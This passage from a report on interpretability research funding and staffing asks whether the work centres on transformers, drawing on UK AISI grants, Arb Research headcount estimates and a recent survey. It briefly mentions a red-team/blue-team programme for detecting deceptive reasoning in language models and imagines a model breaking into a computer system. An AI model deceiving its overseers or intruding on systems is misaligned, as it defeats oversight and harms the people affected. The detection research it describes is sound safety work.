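Schmidt Sciences, another charitable funder, concentrates on language models and especially on deception. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a programme in which red teams and blue teams compete to see whether anyone can detect deceptive reasoning, and the blue teams don't know in advance what they are looking for. This is a demanding test of whether a tool works. It would also test whether a tool carries over across architectures if the organisers used models with different ones, but the description doesn't mention that.

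The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a much wider scope. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications, and that 101 of those applications were shortlisted and 60 received grants. The project has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic is a partner too, so laboratories also influence the field as funders.

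UK AISI describes three of the 60 projects. In one, economists are designing rules and incentives for AI systems, which doesn't concern network architecture. Another is building an AI system that separates proposing hypotheses from checking them. The third, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, studies a training procedure whose results should be easier to predict. That idea is general, but one of the planned experiments tests a change to transformer attention blocks. These three projects were chosen to illustrate variety, so they can't establish how the other 57 divide between general and architecture-specific work.

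### Where the researchers are

Funding figures cover only part of the work, because many interpretability researchers work for companies that don't publish their budgets. Arb Research estimates the number of full-time researchers in each line of work and names some of the funders. The table lists the lines of work most relevant to whether insights carry over between architectures.

| Line of work | Estimated full-time researchers | Funders named |
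|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of circuits | 100–200 | None listed |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | Leading laboratories, Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Causal abstraction | 10–30 | Academic groups, Google DeepMind, Goodfire |
| Developmental interpretability | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
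| Structure and geometry of representations | 10–50 | Academic groups, Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Safety of brain-like AGI | 1–5 | Astera Institute |

These numbers are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. One person may also work on several lines of research, so the numbers don't add up to a headcount.

Taken at face value, the figures give 150 to 300 researchers for reverse engineering and sparse coding, and 30 to 130 for the three programmes that start from general mathematics (causal abstraction, developmental interpretability and the geometry of representations). The first group could be anywhere from slightly larger than the second to ten times its size. Developmental interpretability has no laboratory among its listed funders, so it may depend more on a few charitable funds.

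The last row most closely matches Steven Byrnes's view that a different kind of AI will replace language models. Byrnes is the only researcher Arb Research names in that row. Even at the top of the range, far fewer people work on that possibility than on language models.

These divisions don't show which architectures were studied, because a general method may have been tested only on transformers. The papers' titles are a little more informative. Arb Research lists 33 pieces of work under reverse engineering, and one title mentions a recurrent network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban. None of the titles under sparse coding mentions a state-space model. Titles are a crude guide, since many don't name any architecture, but studies of Mamba and its relatives were clearly a small part of the year's work.

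Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their November 2026 survey. They sort the field into six orientations:

- pragmatic work on immediate safety problems
- ambitious work towards complete understanding
- developmental work on how models learn
- work that traces behaviour to its causes over time
- introspective work, in which models explain themselves
- automated work

They find that the aims of all six are largely independent of architecture, but that the standard methods and representative studies focus "almost entirely on transformers".

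Some literature reviews make the concentration look even stronger because of how they select papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) favours work on modern transformers, includes related architectures only where the methods are relevant, and excludes "unrelated neural architectures". Someone who learned the field from such a review would see few of the experiments that could test whether interpretability methods carry over to other architectures.

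### Deliberate bets and convenience

A laboratory or funder that deliberately chose to study one design in depth as a way to understand others would give some reason to expect the work to carry over. By that standard, OpenAI's weight-sparse project is the clearest example. It is openly based on the idea that circuits recur from one transformer to another, though this is still transfer within a single architecture.

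Anthropic's earlier programme was a bet on detailed explanation, but Lindsey describes its subject as neural networks in general. The company studied its own models, whatever their design, and if it changed its architecture, its researchers would presumably study the new one. Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn is a bet on usefulness.

Much of the remaining concentration probably comes from convenience. Studying how a circuit forms requires copies of a model from many points in training. Barez and colleagues note that these are hard to obtain, so researchers tend to return to the few model families that have them, such as Pythia. Transformers are also easier to study because TransformerLens already supports the usual experiments and Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing tools. A newcomer to Mamba may have to write code before testing anything. Funders can add to the concentration by preferring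 subjects their evaluators understand, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its call.

Commercial need is probably the strongest influence on laboratories. When a company's model breaks into someone's computer system, the company needs to explain that model. An experiment on a small Mamba model would not provide that explanation, even if it taught researchers a lot about universality.

Barez and colleagues suggest estimating, before any large investment in interpretability, how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money. They treat the division of resources among the six orientations as an open problem. Their advice on choosing between the orientations depends on goals, such as immediate safety or long-term guarantees, and not on architecture. The funding calls described here include no estimate of the value of work on a second architecture either.

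If convenience explains most of the concentration, research could quickly spread to other architectures without anyone planning it. A developer that adopts a hybrid model and wants to investigate its behaviour has to account for the recurrent layers too, as Alibaba would with Qwen3.5. Academic groups that use open models would encounter the same layers once hybrids became the easiest models to download and study.
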